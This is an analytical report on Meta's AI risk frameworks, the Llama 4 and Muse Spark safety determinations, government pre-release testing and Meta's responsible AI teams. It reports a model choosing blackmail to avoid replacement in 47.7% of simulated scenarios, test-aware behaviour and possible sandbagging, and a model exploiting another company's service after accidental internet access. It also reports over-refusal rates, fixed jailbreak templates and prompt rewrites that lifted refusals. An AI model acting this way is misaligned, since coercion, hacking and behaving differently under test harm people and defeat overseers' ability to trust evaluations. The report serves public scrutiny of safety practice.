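Llama 4 was out of scope under the glossary's definition. Under the introduction's definition, Maverick was a borderline case and Scout probably fell short because it scored 57.2% on GPQA Diamond. If Meta considered the models out of scope, it made no determination, and their release doesn't indicate how Meta would rate them.

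It seems more likely than not that Meta applied the framework to Llama 4. The cyber passage on the model card matches the framework's list of outcomes too closely to be a coincidence. Meta also later rated Code World Model under the framework, even though it was a small, specialised model that Meta found weaker than other open models on many tests. It would be odd to apply the policy to that model and exempt the flagship Llama release of the same year. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Meta could have settled the question with one sentence on the model card.

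### How rival models could affect the rating

Even if Meta applied the framework in full, the result could depend on what its competitors had released. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. The Center for AI Policy, writing in the week Meta published the framework, asked what happens if another model would enable the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could manage it alone. The framework does not clearly cover either case.

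Suppose two companies have each built a model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon. If the first company publishes its weights, the scenario can occur without the second company's model. On a literal reading, the second model then does not uniquely enable the scenario, so its developer could rate it below critical even though it is just as dangerous. The uplift test could also lead to a lower rating, because people in the control group may use existing AI models. The second company could then find no significant uplift and rate its model as moderate.

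Another rule could take the scenario out of the framework. Meta includes a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that it cannot currently be caused with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost, or by the same kind of attacker. Meta wrote that it may remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria. If a competitor's model made an outcome achievable, Meta could in principle stop testing for it.

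These rules follow the same reasoning as Manning's defence of LLaMA 1, that withholding a model prevents little harm if something as good is already available. But the framework's phrase "existing AI models" covers closed models as well as open ones, even though a closed model's developer can still refuse requests and ban users. Meta compared Code World Model only with open models when assessing it, which is the fairer comparison, but the framework does not require this.

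For Llama 4, the obvious rival was DeepSeek v3.1, whose weights were already public. Meta described Maverick as only competitive with it on coding and reasoning, so it would have been hard to argue that any text-based attack depended on Maverick. This makes a moderate rating quite plausible. But Meta also promoted Llama 4 for features that could matter to an attacker, including image understanding and low running costs. When compressed, Scout fits on a single high-end processor. Under the framework, Meta can consider an attacker's costs and access to computing power, and a model that is no more capable than its rivals could still add risk by being much easier to run. Meta did not disclose whether it considered this.

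The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta treats a model as a serious concern only if it has "all" of the capabilities a scenario requires, so a model that helped with one important step would not qualify. This is partly unfair, because a model can reach the high threshold by greatly improving performance on key tasks without enabling a whole scenario. But Meta checks for all the capabilities first and uses the result to decide whether to do the deeper tests. A model that lacked one capability might never undergo the uplift study that would have shown how much it helped with the rest.

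Meta released Llama 4 under this wording, then changed it when it replaced the framework in 2026. The new thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Because two equally dangerous models can both contribute substantially, the new wording at least removes the need to show that an attack depends on one particular model.

### Meta's case for disclosing less

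The framework mentions only a plan to keep sharing "relevant information", so Meta did not break a promise by leaving the rating off the model card. That standard is so loose that a card with a conclusion on cybersecurity and a description of the other tests arguably meets it. Meta had also warned that it did not run a fixed set of evaluations on every model, so there was no basis for expecting a particular list of results.

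Open weights are arguably a form of transparency, because outsiders who distrust Meta's tests can download the model and run their own. Meta wrote in the framework that this lets the wider community assess its models independently. For some purposes this access is better than anything a closed developer offers, because researchers can retrain the model, remove its refusals and look for abilities hidden in the original version without Meta's permission. Outside testers have included Promptfoo, which ran Maverick through 39 categories of security test and classed the problems in three as critical.

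Outside testing of this sort begins after the weights are public, too late to affect the decision to publish them. Government bodies and contractors can test a model earlier if the developer lets them, but Stanford CRFM found no disclosure that any outside organisation had evaluated Llama 4 before release. Independent testers also can't work out Meta's reasoning from the weights. They may be able to measure how well Maverick answers questions about viruses, but they can't determine how much help Meta would have considered significant.

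Meta withheld the individual steps of its threat scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security, and a list of the exact abilities an attacker needs could help an attacker. That concern does not apply to a rating of moderate or a percentage score on a multiple-choice test. Meta published both for Code World Model, and in 2026 its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* stated that Muse Spark's residual risks were acceptable.

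## A published determination for comparison: Muse Spark

Muse Spark has powered Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, since April 2026. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's newer AI division, built the model, and Meta kept its weights private. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta published the kind of risk determination that it had left off the Llama 4 card. It rated the chemical and biological risk "high" before mitigations and "moderate or lower" after them, and the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower".

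### The revised framework

Meta made these judgements under a new version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The next day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced both the policy and the Muse Spark results.

Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. The older, stricter test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, is now only one of two ways to reach the critical threshold. The new test should put more models in the high category, although "material" is about as vague as "significant" was.

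Meta also changed the consequence of a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because the 2025 version already let Meta release such a model after reducing its risk to moderate. Meta now also assigns the threshold before mitigation and assesses the residual risk separately, which is more useful because readers can see whether a release depended on safeguards. Nobody outside Meta can tell this for Llama 4.

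The new policy also defines its scope better. A model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the risk areas, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Meta promises a report with a risk rating for every frontier release, open or closed. Maverick would probably have qualified because it did better than Meta's earlier models on graduate-level science. Releasing it without a published rating would then have broken the policy.

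Loss of control, the new risk area, means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta focuses on its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it in use, both of which would have to fail before control was lost.

### Why Meta rated the chemical and biological risk high

Meta looked for significant uplift from Llama 3.1 and reported finding none. With Muse Spark, it put the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, by asking whether it could rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. Meta decided that it could not rule this out.

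Part of the evidence came from tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also ran these tests on Llama 4 Maverick, so the two models' results can be compared directly.

| Test | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.2% | 51.9% | 48.0% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
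| Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 55.7% | 44.9% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| Biology knowledge with possible use in weapons | 88.4% | 85.9% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| Analysis of DNA sequences, with software tools | 97.3% | 75.5% | 96.5% | 93.7% |

Muse Spark scored well above human experts on the first three tests. But much of this knowledge has legitimate uses, and Meta found it hard to judge what score would mean the model could help someone in the real world. So it worked with Faculty, an outside company, on 44 tasks that represent specific obstacles to an attack. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the available points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%.

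| Type of task | Muse Spark, possibly or likely enabling | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Muse Spark reached the lower mark on 30 tasks in total, and the open model, which Meta did not name, reached it on 29. Meta had rated Code World Model moderate because comparable open models were already available. By the same reasoning, it could have argued that Muse Spark added little risk, but it rated Muse Spark high, which suggests that the change of standard affected the rating.

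These results are rough. Several of the chemical tasks shared one format, the experts disagreed about what should count as a critical failure, and the unnamed open model graded every answer, including its own. Meta did not report a trial with human participants, so the scores measure what the model can write, not what a person could do with it. On the other hand, Meta gave the models no internet access or other tools and expected a full product to score higher. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers.

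### What brought the rating down

Meta described three kinds of protection: refusing dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who persistently seek harmful help, and looking for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. It withheld most details of the last two to avoid weakening them, so the published evidence is mostly about refusals.

On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and related research, Meta AI refused 98.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.5%. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because Meta tested its own finished product but accessed the other models through developer interfaces, which bypass any extra protections in the competitors' apps. Meta AI also refused more than 92% of the prompts under each of five standard attacks, such as rewriting the request as a poem.

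The framework's example pass marks for this test are 80% refusals or safe answers to ordinary prompts, and 40% under attack. Meta AI passed easily, but the second mark is lenient, since a system could give unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts under attack and still pass. Meta also published the marks on the same day it announced Muse Spark's safety results, so outsiders cannot treat them as targets Meta had publicly committed to in advance.

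The larger gap is that all five attacks were fixed templates, while a persistent attacker would change approach after each refusal. Meta said it planned to investigate such adaptive attacks for chemical and biological topics, and it had already tried them on harmful requests in general. In those general tests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without the product's protections, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The chemical and biological refusals may hold up much better than that, but the published tests don't show it. The lower rating therefore relies partly on monitoring that outsiders cannot assess.

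The added protections also increased false refusals. By itself, Muse Spark wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. In Meta AI's default mode, the rate was 30.3%.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Meta based the cyber rating solely on what the model could do. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated challenges but none of the ten scenarios that required breaking through several machines in sequence. These failures are fairly strong support for a moderate rating, because the framework's compromised-network scenario involves chaining many such steps.

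For loss of control, Meta judged that the model was not good enough at sustained research to speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task without doing noticeably worse at the task.

In 234 simulated scenarios, the model being tested managed a company's email and faced either replacement or a conflict with its assigned goal. It could preserve its position or goal only through harmful acts such as blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate, and with a margin of error of about five points, Muse Spark was not clearly below it. Meta applies that limit only to models that have reached certain capabilities, and Meta AI did not work as an independent agent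 of this kind. The scenarios are also artificial. Even so, a 50% limit is generous when two competing models took no harmful actions.

### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, an independent organisation, tested whether Muse Spark would covertly work against its developer's intentions. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes named Apollo, and gave the test as a reason for behaving well. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

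Meta then searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It found them in nearly a fifth of the samples from public benchmarks, but in 2% or less of those from its own unpublished tests. In 3 of 20 alignment evaluations, the model behaved significantly differently when it expressed this suspicion. The model expressed almost no suspicion in Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, and Meta concluded that its risk ratings were still valid.

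That conclusion is safest for chemistry and biology, where Meta had already rated the unprotected model high. It matters more for the other two areas, whose ratings depend on the model doing poorly at certain tasks, because a model that deliberately held back would look safer than it was. Meta found insufficient evidence that the model had done this, but acknowledged that a model could be aware of a test without writing that it was, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule out very sophisticated underperformance.

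### Who made the decision

The key decision-makers for Muse Spark were Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with a sign-off on the risk ratings. Naming these roles is a clear improvement on Llama 4, for which Meta had not identified any decision-makers, even by job title.

The arrangement is not very independent, however. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer approves deployment and also supervises the director, who carries out the risk assessment that could stop a release. The board of directors oversees compliance in general, but outside bodies still have no vote.

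### What the same finding would mean for open weights

Meta's conclusion about Muse Spark applies to the model inside a particular service. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version, released that June, that reasons for longer and coordinates several copies of the model. Meta gave it the same ratings, before and after mitigations, but did not repeat the hands-on hacking tests, explaining that people using the chat interface could not connect the tools such attacks need. Someone with the model's weights could connect any tools they liked.

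The rest of the comparison is an inference, because Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights in April. If it had, its monitoring and filters would not have covered private copies, and users could have trained away the refusals. They might not even have needed to retrain the model, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls the system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before a conversation. To get useful answers to the 44 attack-related tasks, Meta's testers rewrote this prompt to rule out refusals on these topics. They used the same method on the open-weight models, and it reduced refusals enough for testing, although one model still refused many of the tasks.

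Meta had also introduced Muse Spark gradually, giving early versions with the chemical and biological protections already on to a small percentage of users. A developer can stop this kind of trial if something goes wrong, which isn't possible with a release of open weights.

In its framework, Meta says that for an open release it will consider attackers who retrain the model, and will train the model on specialist material to estimate the most it could do. The Muse Spark report includes no tests of malicious fine-tuning, because Meta assumed that users would not have the weights. The framework also requires stronger protection against theft of the weights once a model reaches the high threshold. It does not forbid an open release at that level, but it is hard to see how Meta could publish the weights while still protecting them from theft.

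A developer could still try to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, such as by removing certain material from the training data. Meta's April announcement listed data filtering among Muse Spark's protections, yet the model still reached the high threshold before Meta applied its other safeguards. The surest way to justify publishing the weights of such a model would be to show that it was not very capable. Meta's cyber rating comes closest to showing this, though Meta would have to test the model again after retraining it.

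Given Maverick's lower biology scores, Meta could plausibly have rated Llama 4 moderate on capability alone. If the rating depended on refusals or Llama Guard, Meta's case for Muse Spark would not support it.

### Muse Glimmer and the delay to Muse

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reported that Meta trained it mainly by distillation from Muse Spark, which means teaching a smaller model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to possible next words. Distillation could pass on some of the knowledge behind Muse Spark's high rating, although a much smaller model would probably retain less. Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify it.

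It is unclear whether Meta has published a risk determination for Glimmer. The framework may not require one, because a small model weaker than Muse Spark could fall outside its definition of frontier AI. A larger release would test the policy better. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, Zuckerberg said Meta would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. The framework calls for an updated report when a closed model is released openly, and Meta would have to explain in that report which protections still worked once anyone could alter the model.

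In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse by several months to focus on safety and security. It is not entirely clear which product he meant. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it an advanced model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo"* (2026) described it as Meta's personal AI agent. He did not say in the statement when Muse was originally due to launch, what testers had found, or whether the framework had required the delay.

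Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay when he did, because Amodei had called days earlier for the industry to slow down and Zuckerberg was arguing that each company could set a safe pace by itself. He presented the delay as ordinary work that Meta had done without asking its competitors to go first. He may well be right, but his own account is the only public evidence of why Meta delayed.

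## Government testing of Llama models

Meta ran most of the safety tests on Llama and decided when to release it. A government body could have checked the results independently. The UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute for this kind of work between late 2023 and early 2024, but there appears to be no public evidence that either tested a Llama model before release.

Discussions of government testing often confuse four things: a company's promise to let a government test its models, actual access to a model before release, government testing of weights that are already public, and the publication of any findings. A promise does not guarantee access before release, and a government can test public weights without the developer's help.

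| Case | Promise to allow testing | Access before release | Test of public weights | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON hacker convention, August 2023 | Meta volunteered Llama 2 | No | Llama 2, weeks after release | Meta gave the attendance but no scores |
| UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | Yes, voluntary | None reported for Llama | None | None |
| Anthropic's new model, June 2024 (for comparison) | Yes, voluntary | Yes, to the UK institute | Not applicable | UK institute planned to publish part |
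| Joint exercise by three institutes, late 2024 | Not needed | No | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, mainly about methods |
| Proposed US agreement, June 2026 | Meta said it hoped to sign | None reported | None | None |

### What Meta agreed to at Bletchley Park

The UK held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Separately, according to the UK AI Safety Institute, 11 countries and the leading AI developers, including Meta, agreed at the summit to "collaborate on safety evaluations". Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* confused the two agreements, describing the companies' agreement to voluntary testing as the origin of the declaration.

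Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described the companies' promise in more definite terms than the institute did. The AI Safety Newsletter quotes him as saying that they and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". A test of Llama 3 after its release would have satisfied the institute's wording but not Sunak's. Neither wording commits a company to hand over every model or to wait for the results before release.

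Shortly before the summit, Meta told the UK government that it had already agreed, in the White House commitments, to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Its examples were public documents, such as the Llama 2 paper and model card, which are useful to a government but contain only what Meta chose to publish.

In February 2024, The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* summarised a Financial Times report that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if they revealed a risk. The Verge added that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky.

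### Early access in 2024

Politico, citing four unnamed people close to the matter, reported in the spring of 2024 that testing was not going as Sunak had described. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access to models before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

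Clegg gave Politico a different explanation for Meta. He argued that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. A company that releases a model worldwide could indeed face many institutes asking for similar tests, but institutes can share their work. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that Anthropic gave the UK institute its latest model before launching it in June 2024, and that the US institute also received the results.

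Hersey also wrote that the UK institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far. The article appeared on 21 June 2024, two months after the first Llama 3 models and about a month before Llama 3.1. Though not an official statement, it is fairly good evidence that the institute had no early access to the April models. Meta could still have shared the 405B model in the last few weeks before its release.

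Meta does not seem to have given the US institute early access to its models either. Meta belonged to the institute's consortium, along with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Consortium members support the institute's work, but joining does not commit them to hand over models. The institute announced agreements for model access with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported. Meta was not part of the announcement, and Llama 3.1 had already been public for five weeks.

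The sources one would expect to report a government test of Llama before release do not appear to mention one. Meta's papers and model cards describe work by its own staff and outside experts. The US institute's announcements of its testing agreements name other companies, as does press coverage of early access. For Llama 4, Stanford CRFM found no disclosure of any outside evaluation before release.

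Meta's silence is fairly strong evidence that no government tested the model beforehand, because a company that wants to defend a controversial release has good reason to mention such a test. It isn't proof, since governments do some of this work out of public view and Meta could have shared a model informally.

### Tests of weights that were already public

Meta submitted Llama 2 to a red-teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023, alongside models from Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Stability. The White House supported the event, which Meta called the largest public red-teaming exercise for AI up to then. Meta counted it as part of its external red teaming of Llama 2.

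Meta reported the number of participants but not how often they succeeded against Llama 2, what kinds of harmful output they obtained or how it compared with the other models. The event shows that Meta was willing to let strangers attack its model in public, but without those results it gives little evidence of how safe the model was. A large crowd at a convention is probably good at finding odd failures that a small team would miss, but testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes specialists and more time.

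The better-documented government test used Llama 3.1 405B. In late 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing, reported on a joint testing trial. The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the model on three public benchmarks, with input from other members. One was GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the exercise focused on how institutes in different countries could align their methods "rather than on producing novel or safety-oriented results". If two institutes give the same model the same test and get different scores, they need to know why before they can rely on each other's work. Children's arithmetic problems are an easy, familiar benchmark and a sensible place to start.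 But a model's ability to solve them has no bearing on whether Meta should have released it, so the exercise does not count as a government safety check of Llama.

The network did not explain why it picked Llama, beyond noting that it was an open model. Open weights help with this kind of testing because each institute can run an identical copy on its own computers. With a closed model, the developer might change the model between one institute's test and the next.

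The network later ran an exercise on testing models in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise, whose nine participants included Japan, Kenya, France and the UK institute. Another exercise covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The EU's AI Office helped to run its cybersecurity strand, which the European Commission describes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It is unclear whether either exercise included a Llama model. The multilingual exercise would have been relevant because Meta had found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages.

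### The agreement Meta had not signed by June 2026

In 2025, the UK institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and it already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

NIST, which houses CAISI, describes what such an agreement involves in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate a model before and after public release, and can work in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models that were still unreleased. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which implies that the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

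On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that this account rested on the newspaper's reporting and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents.

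Meta responded to the story by saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which became the title of an article by Hale (2026). Sabah's *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, a Turkish news report, attributed the statement to company officials who spoke to Reuters and also said that Meta shared the goal of advancing American leadership in AI.

There appear to be no later reports that Meta has signed an agreement. The terms are also unknown, so it is unclear whether an agreement would cover only closed models such as Muse Spark or future open releases as well. Microsoft announced a testing agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. It is unclear whether Meta has a similar agreement with the institute.

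Clegg's 2024 explanation looks weaker in light of this. If Meta avoided the UK institute because it preferred to work with the American one, it had about two years to reach a testing agreement there, as its competitors did. There may be a good reason for the delay, such as a dispute over terms, but Meta has not given one publicly.

Meta uses private testers, including Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, reported that Irregular accidentally gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which is not a Llama model.

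According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Meta also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that focuses on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor could give outsiders more reason to trust Meta's process, but hiring an auditor that Meta would choose and pay is different from giving a government access.

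### The exemption for open weights

Meta's next open-weight model may not go through the main federal testing programme, even if Meta signs with CAISI. On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI developers that the voluntary tests would not include open-weight models, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by CNA, *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The story gives Llama as an example of an open model.

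The officials had not published the rules, and *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported that the rules might remain private. The details therefore come from people who attended the meeting or knew about it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the programme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that Meta might not have to submit any models. This could explain why there has been no news of a signature since June, though no source makes that connection.

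The exemption has support in the industry and the government. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued that open models help the long-term development of AI and strengthen its security, according to The Straits Times. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source models had a "tremendous role" to play and warned that a regulatory regime would be out of date almost immediately. But Amodei wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, and some officials had considered restricting open weights.

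### Whether public weights make early access less necessary

The best argument for exempting open models is that a government can examine them more thoroughly than closed ones after release. CAISI depends on the developer of a closed model to supply a version without safeguards, but it could remove Llama 3.1's safeguards on its own by retraining the published weights. It could also keep the model for years and retest it whenever methods improve.

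If CAISI has already tested a stronger closed model without its safeguards, it has a rough idea of the most that a weaker open model could do. Testing every small Llama release before publication would then use up specialists' time for little benefit. Skipping these tests would have been reasonable for the two smallest Llama 3.2 models, for example. This argument weakens as open models catch up with closed ones, and The Straits Times reported that recent Chinese open models rivalled the best American systems.

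Relying on tests after release is risky because Meta can't recall the weights. If CAISI found that a published Llama model gave significant help with a biological attack, Meta could withhold the next version and the government could strengthen its defences, but copies of the published model would remain. On this point the exemption is backwards, because early testing is requested only for models that a developer can still withdraw after release.

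Early access is also compatible with releasing the weights openly later. Meta could give an institute the final weights a few weeks before publishing them, and the public would still get everything it gets now, after a short delay. That delay seems minor for the 405B model, since Meta had announced it three months before releasing it.

It is less clear how much an early test would have achieved. The UK institute had no power to stop a release, and CAISI's agreements leave improvements to the developer, so a test by either could have affected Llama only if Meta had been willing to delay or change a release in response. But if a test had produced a worrying result, the government could at least have warned Meta, and perhaps the public, while there was still time to act.

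## Meta's responsible AI teams and the automation of risk reviews

There is no public sign that a government tested any Llama model before release, so the people best placed to stop a release worked at Meta. Meta's documents for Llama 2 and Llama 4 don't name anyone who could have stopped one. Some information comes from press reports about the teams that Meta set up to look for harm and later broke up, and about its pre-launch product reviews.

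### The teams Meta broke up

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook (Meta's name until 2021), founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, looked for ways new products could harm society and consulted academics, privacy specialists and users. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims and would find other jobs for most of the members. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the company thought separate teams for specific issues would work better than one general team. Meta was also cutting costs after its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier.

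The team closed five months before LLaMA 1 was released, so it could not have had a say in any Llama release. Its former director, Zvika Krieger, later became a prominent critic of Meta's automated reviews.

The Responsible AI team lasted longer. McKay, in *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, dated it to 2019, while *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a 2022 news item, said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge of it in 2018. Candela had helped design Facebook's recommendation algorithm, and his job was to reduce its tendency to promote disinformation, hate speech and other divisive content. The team therefore started with the ranking of posts, well before Meta had a chatbot.

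Meta laid off some of its Responsible AI team in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and broke up the rest that November. Most members joined the generative AI group, which builds products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) dates the generative AI group to February 2023, the month Meta released LLaMA 1. Meta said the change would "enhance collaboration and proximity to core product development", Computing reported. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, said the former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

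Meta's explanation makes some sense for Llama. Much of the safety work on these models happens during training, and specialists who work alongside the engineers can find problems sooner and understand them better. But a specialist who wants to delay a model may have to persuade a manager whose job is to release it, whereas one on a separate team can take the objection to someone else. Meta talked about collaboration and didn't address this drawback.

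The published testing doesn't show that the break-up made Llama less safe. Eight months afterwards, Meta reported more tests for Llama 3.1 than it had for Llama 2, but it later disclosed much less about Llama 4. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 both came out after the break-up, so the break-up alone can't explain the difference between them.

Meta reorganised its AI work again in 2025. Alexandr Wang joined in June and became Chief AI Officer, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division* (2025), Meta said it wanted less bureaucracy and faster decisions. It is unclear whether any of the 600 worked on model safety, or who held the responsibility for Llama 3 and Llama 4 that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk later had for Muse Spark.

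### How people reviewed Meta's products

Meta's product reviews grew out of a privacy case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. Facebook settled in July 2019, agreeing to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. The 2012 order had required a reasonable privacy programme. According to the FTC's summary (2019), the new order also requires Facebook to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to document its decisions.

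The FTC also arranged for several people to check the company's work. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and they face civil and criminal penalties if they certify falsely. An independent assessor gathers evidence and reports to a board committee of independent directors. Michel Protti, then the company's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that a federal court had approved the settlement in April 2020. He later oversaw the automation of the reviews. Meta faces much weaker outside checks under the Frontier AI Framework, a voluntary policy that it wrote and can change.

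According to Meta, when people ran the reviews, a group of specialists in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields identified a project's privacy risks and decided what had to change before launch. If the group could not agree, it sent the project to a central leadership review and, if necessary, to the chief executive. A separate technical check then verified that the engineers had built the protections the group had asked for.

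Meta reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Investing in Privacy* (2024). A year later, Meta (2025) reported 1,400 a month, or roughly 65 every working day. At that rate, two groups of reviewers could easily reach different conclusions about similar projects.

The reviews had weaknesses from the start. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) acknowledged that the first independent assessment under the FTC order recommended greater use of technology in the company's privacy safeguards. This partly supports Meta's later case for automation. But the assessment also recommended strengthening the privacy organisation's role as an independent body that sets standards, and in early 2025 Meta moved in the other direction.

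Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported on an internal post announcing that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives had complained that the reviews slowed launches. According to Social Media Today's summary of the article, Meta also planned to reassess past decisions it had made on privacy grounds. Giving product teams the final say may have been a bigger change than the automation that followed, because it moved the decision from privacy specialists to the people who wanted to launch.

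### NPR's report on the automated reviews

On 31 May 2025, the US public broadcaster NPR published *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, an article based on internal documents. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, almost all of which people had done until recently.

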